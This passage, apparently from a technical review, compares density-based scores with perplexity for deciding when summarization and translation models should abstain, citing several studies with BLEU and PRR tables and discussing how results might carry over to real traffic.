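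With 100 summaries per dataset, the first 120 withheld must all come from Reddit TIFU and SAMSum. If those 120 were typical of their datasets, withholding them would raise the average quality from 0.54 to 0.59. A filter based only on whether a text is news could withhold all 200 summaries from these two datasets and raise the average to 0.66. It would be a useful baseline, because a score has to beat it to show that it predicts quality rather than text type, but the comparison does not include it.

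For translation, the ranking combines perplexity with input RMD. The model abstains first on the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles, the three sets with the lowest BLEURT scores. It abstains last on the law texts and the held-out part of the training domain.

When translations are filtered by a single score, perplexity leaves better translations if the system withholds less than 65% of them, and input RMD leaves better ones if it withholds more. The law texts may explain part of this difference. They tend to have the lowest RMD, so filtering by RMD leaves a growing share of them as the abstention rate rises. Filtering by perplexity also keeps confidently translated sentences from IT texts and subtitles, whose translations are worse on average.

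The area under the abstention curve weights all abstention rates equally, but few users would accept a translator that refuses two requests in three. The small gap in area between perplexity (0.627) and input RMD (0.623) therefore understates perplexity's advantage in translation at rates a product might use. For summaries, the density score beat perplexity at almost every abstention rate.

### Filtering translations by encoder distance

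Darrin and Piantanida set a single cut-off, chosen so that about 80% of in-domain sentences pass, instead of tracing a whole curve. They then measured the BLEU of the remaining translations. Their Mahalanobis distance uses only encoder states, so the experiment tests input density but does not compare it with output density.

The experiments used small translation models, each for a single language pair. Some shifts changed the domain, to medical or parliamentary text, and others changed the language. The table compares the encoder distance with likelihood, which is equivalent to perplexity.

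| Shift and score | In-domain removed | Shifted removed | Change in BLEU, in-domain | Change in BLEU, shifted | Change in BLEU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, encoder MD | 20.0% | 62.7% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Domain, likelihood | 19.0% | 24.2% | +3.8 | +4.3 | +4.7 |
| Language, encoder MD | 20.0% | 60.1% | +0.1 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Language, likelihood | 19.0% | 64.6% | +5.1 | +4.1 | +9.6 |

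Under domain shift, the encoder distance removed nearly two-thirds of the shifted sentences and the remaining translations were no better. There was little to gain from removing them, because the models translated shifted domains almost as well as their own (43.3 against 46.9 BLEU). Likelihood removed far fewer shifted sentences but raised BLEU by 4.7. (The encoder's overall loss of 0.7 is larger than its loss on either part, possibly because the figures average several models and shifts.)

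Language shift is different because BLEU falls from 60.5 to 18.3, so almost any method that removes shifted sentences improves the average. Filtering by encoder distance adds 5.2 BLEU. Discarding a fifth of in-domain sentences by the same measure changes BLEU by only 0.1, about what random removal would do.

The comparison may favour likelihood, because Darrin and Piantanida fine-tuned the translation model further for that baseline only. The distance also has no background correction. Their plots of the encoder states show several separate clusters, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. Input RMD might have done better, as it did in the 2022 correlations.

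### Output density without a domain shift

Other abstention studies use only the output side, and most test one dataset at a time. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 models on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and Reddit and drew a separate quality-abstention curve for each dataset in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*. Because the curves are separate, a score's results can't improve just because it differs between datasets. They ranked summaries by the model's average log-probability, not by a density score.

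One method replaces the model's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that the output probabilities can reflect how far a case lies from the training data. Adding this layer to an ensemble of ten models generally gave better summaries across abstention rates on all three datasets. The layer also changes the summaries, so the gain may not come from better abstention. The experiments did not include an encoder-side version for comparison.

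*LM-Polygraph* tested decoder distances directly on two 7-billion-parameter decoder-only models. The table gives PRR with ROUGE-L as the quality measure. The hybrid combines the rankings from decoder MD and from a score based on the model's probabilities.

| Model and task | Decoder MD | Decoder RMD | Perplexity | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, XSum | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna, German-English | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
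| Vicuna, French-English | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2, XSum | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, German-English | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, French-English | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Decoder density is close to useless in most of these tests, and in translation the hybrid does worse than perplexity alone. Ren and colleagues found the opposite when they added density to perplexity, probably because their test set mixed several domains, whereas each of these tests has one. Without a domain shift to detect, adding density to a useful score mostly adds noise. *LM-Polygraph* notes that density scores can't identify ambiguous cases within the training domain.

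The later *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* found a similar pattern with Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Its hybrid was among the best methods for question answering and the best on mathematical word problems with Stable LM. But when results from all tasks were grouped by output length, the hybrid had a lower PRR than perplexity in every group. For outputs of 25 to 85 characters, its PRR was 0.02, compared with 0.56 for perplexity.

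The density scores in that benchmark may have been fitted to too little data, since it set aside only 1,000 training examples per dataset. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance matrix fitted to 1,000 of them cannot be inverted, and any distance computed from it depends on how the code works around this. The poor results are therefore weak evidence against properly fitted output density.

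Research on abstention has since moved towards other signals. A year after the original experiments, in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had models judge their own answers.

### From a test mixture to real traffic

No published account seems to describe a deployed summarizer or translator that abstains based on input or output density. The simulations can't replace such an account, because the benefit of abstaining depends on what users send.

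The cut-off that withheld about 60% of the non-news summaries and no news summaries would raise average quality in the test mixture by about 0.05. If the same cut-off withheld 60 of the dialogue summaries from the summarizer that receives 900 BBC articles and 100 chat dialogues, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.68. The system would spare readers 60 mostly poor summaries, but the 900 summaries of BBC articles would be no more reliable than before.
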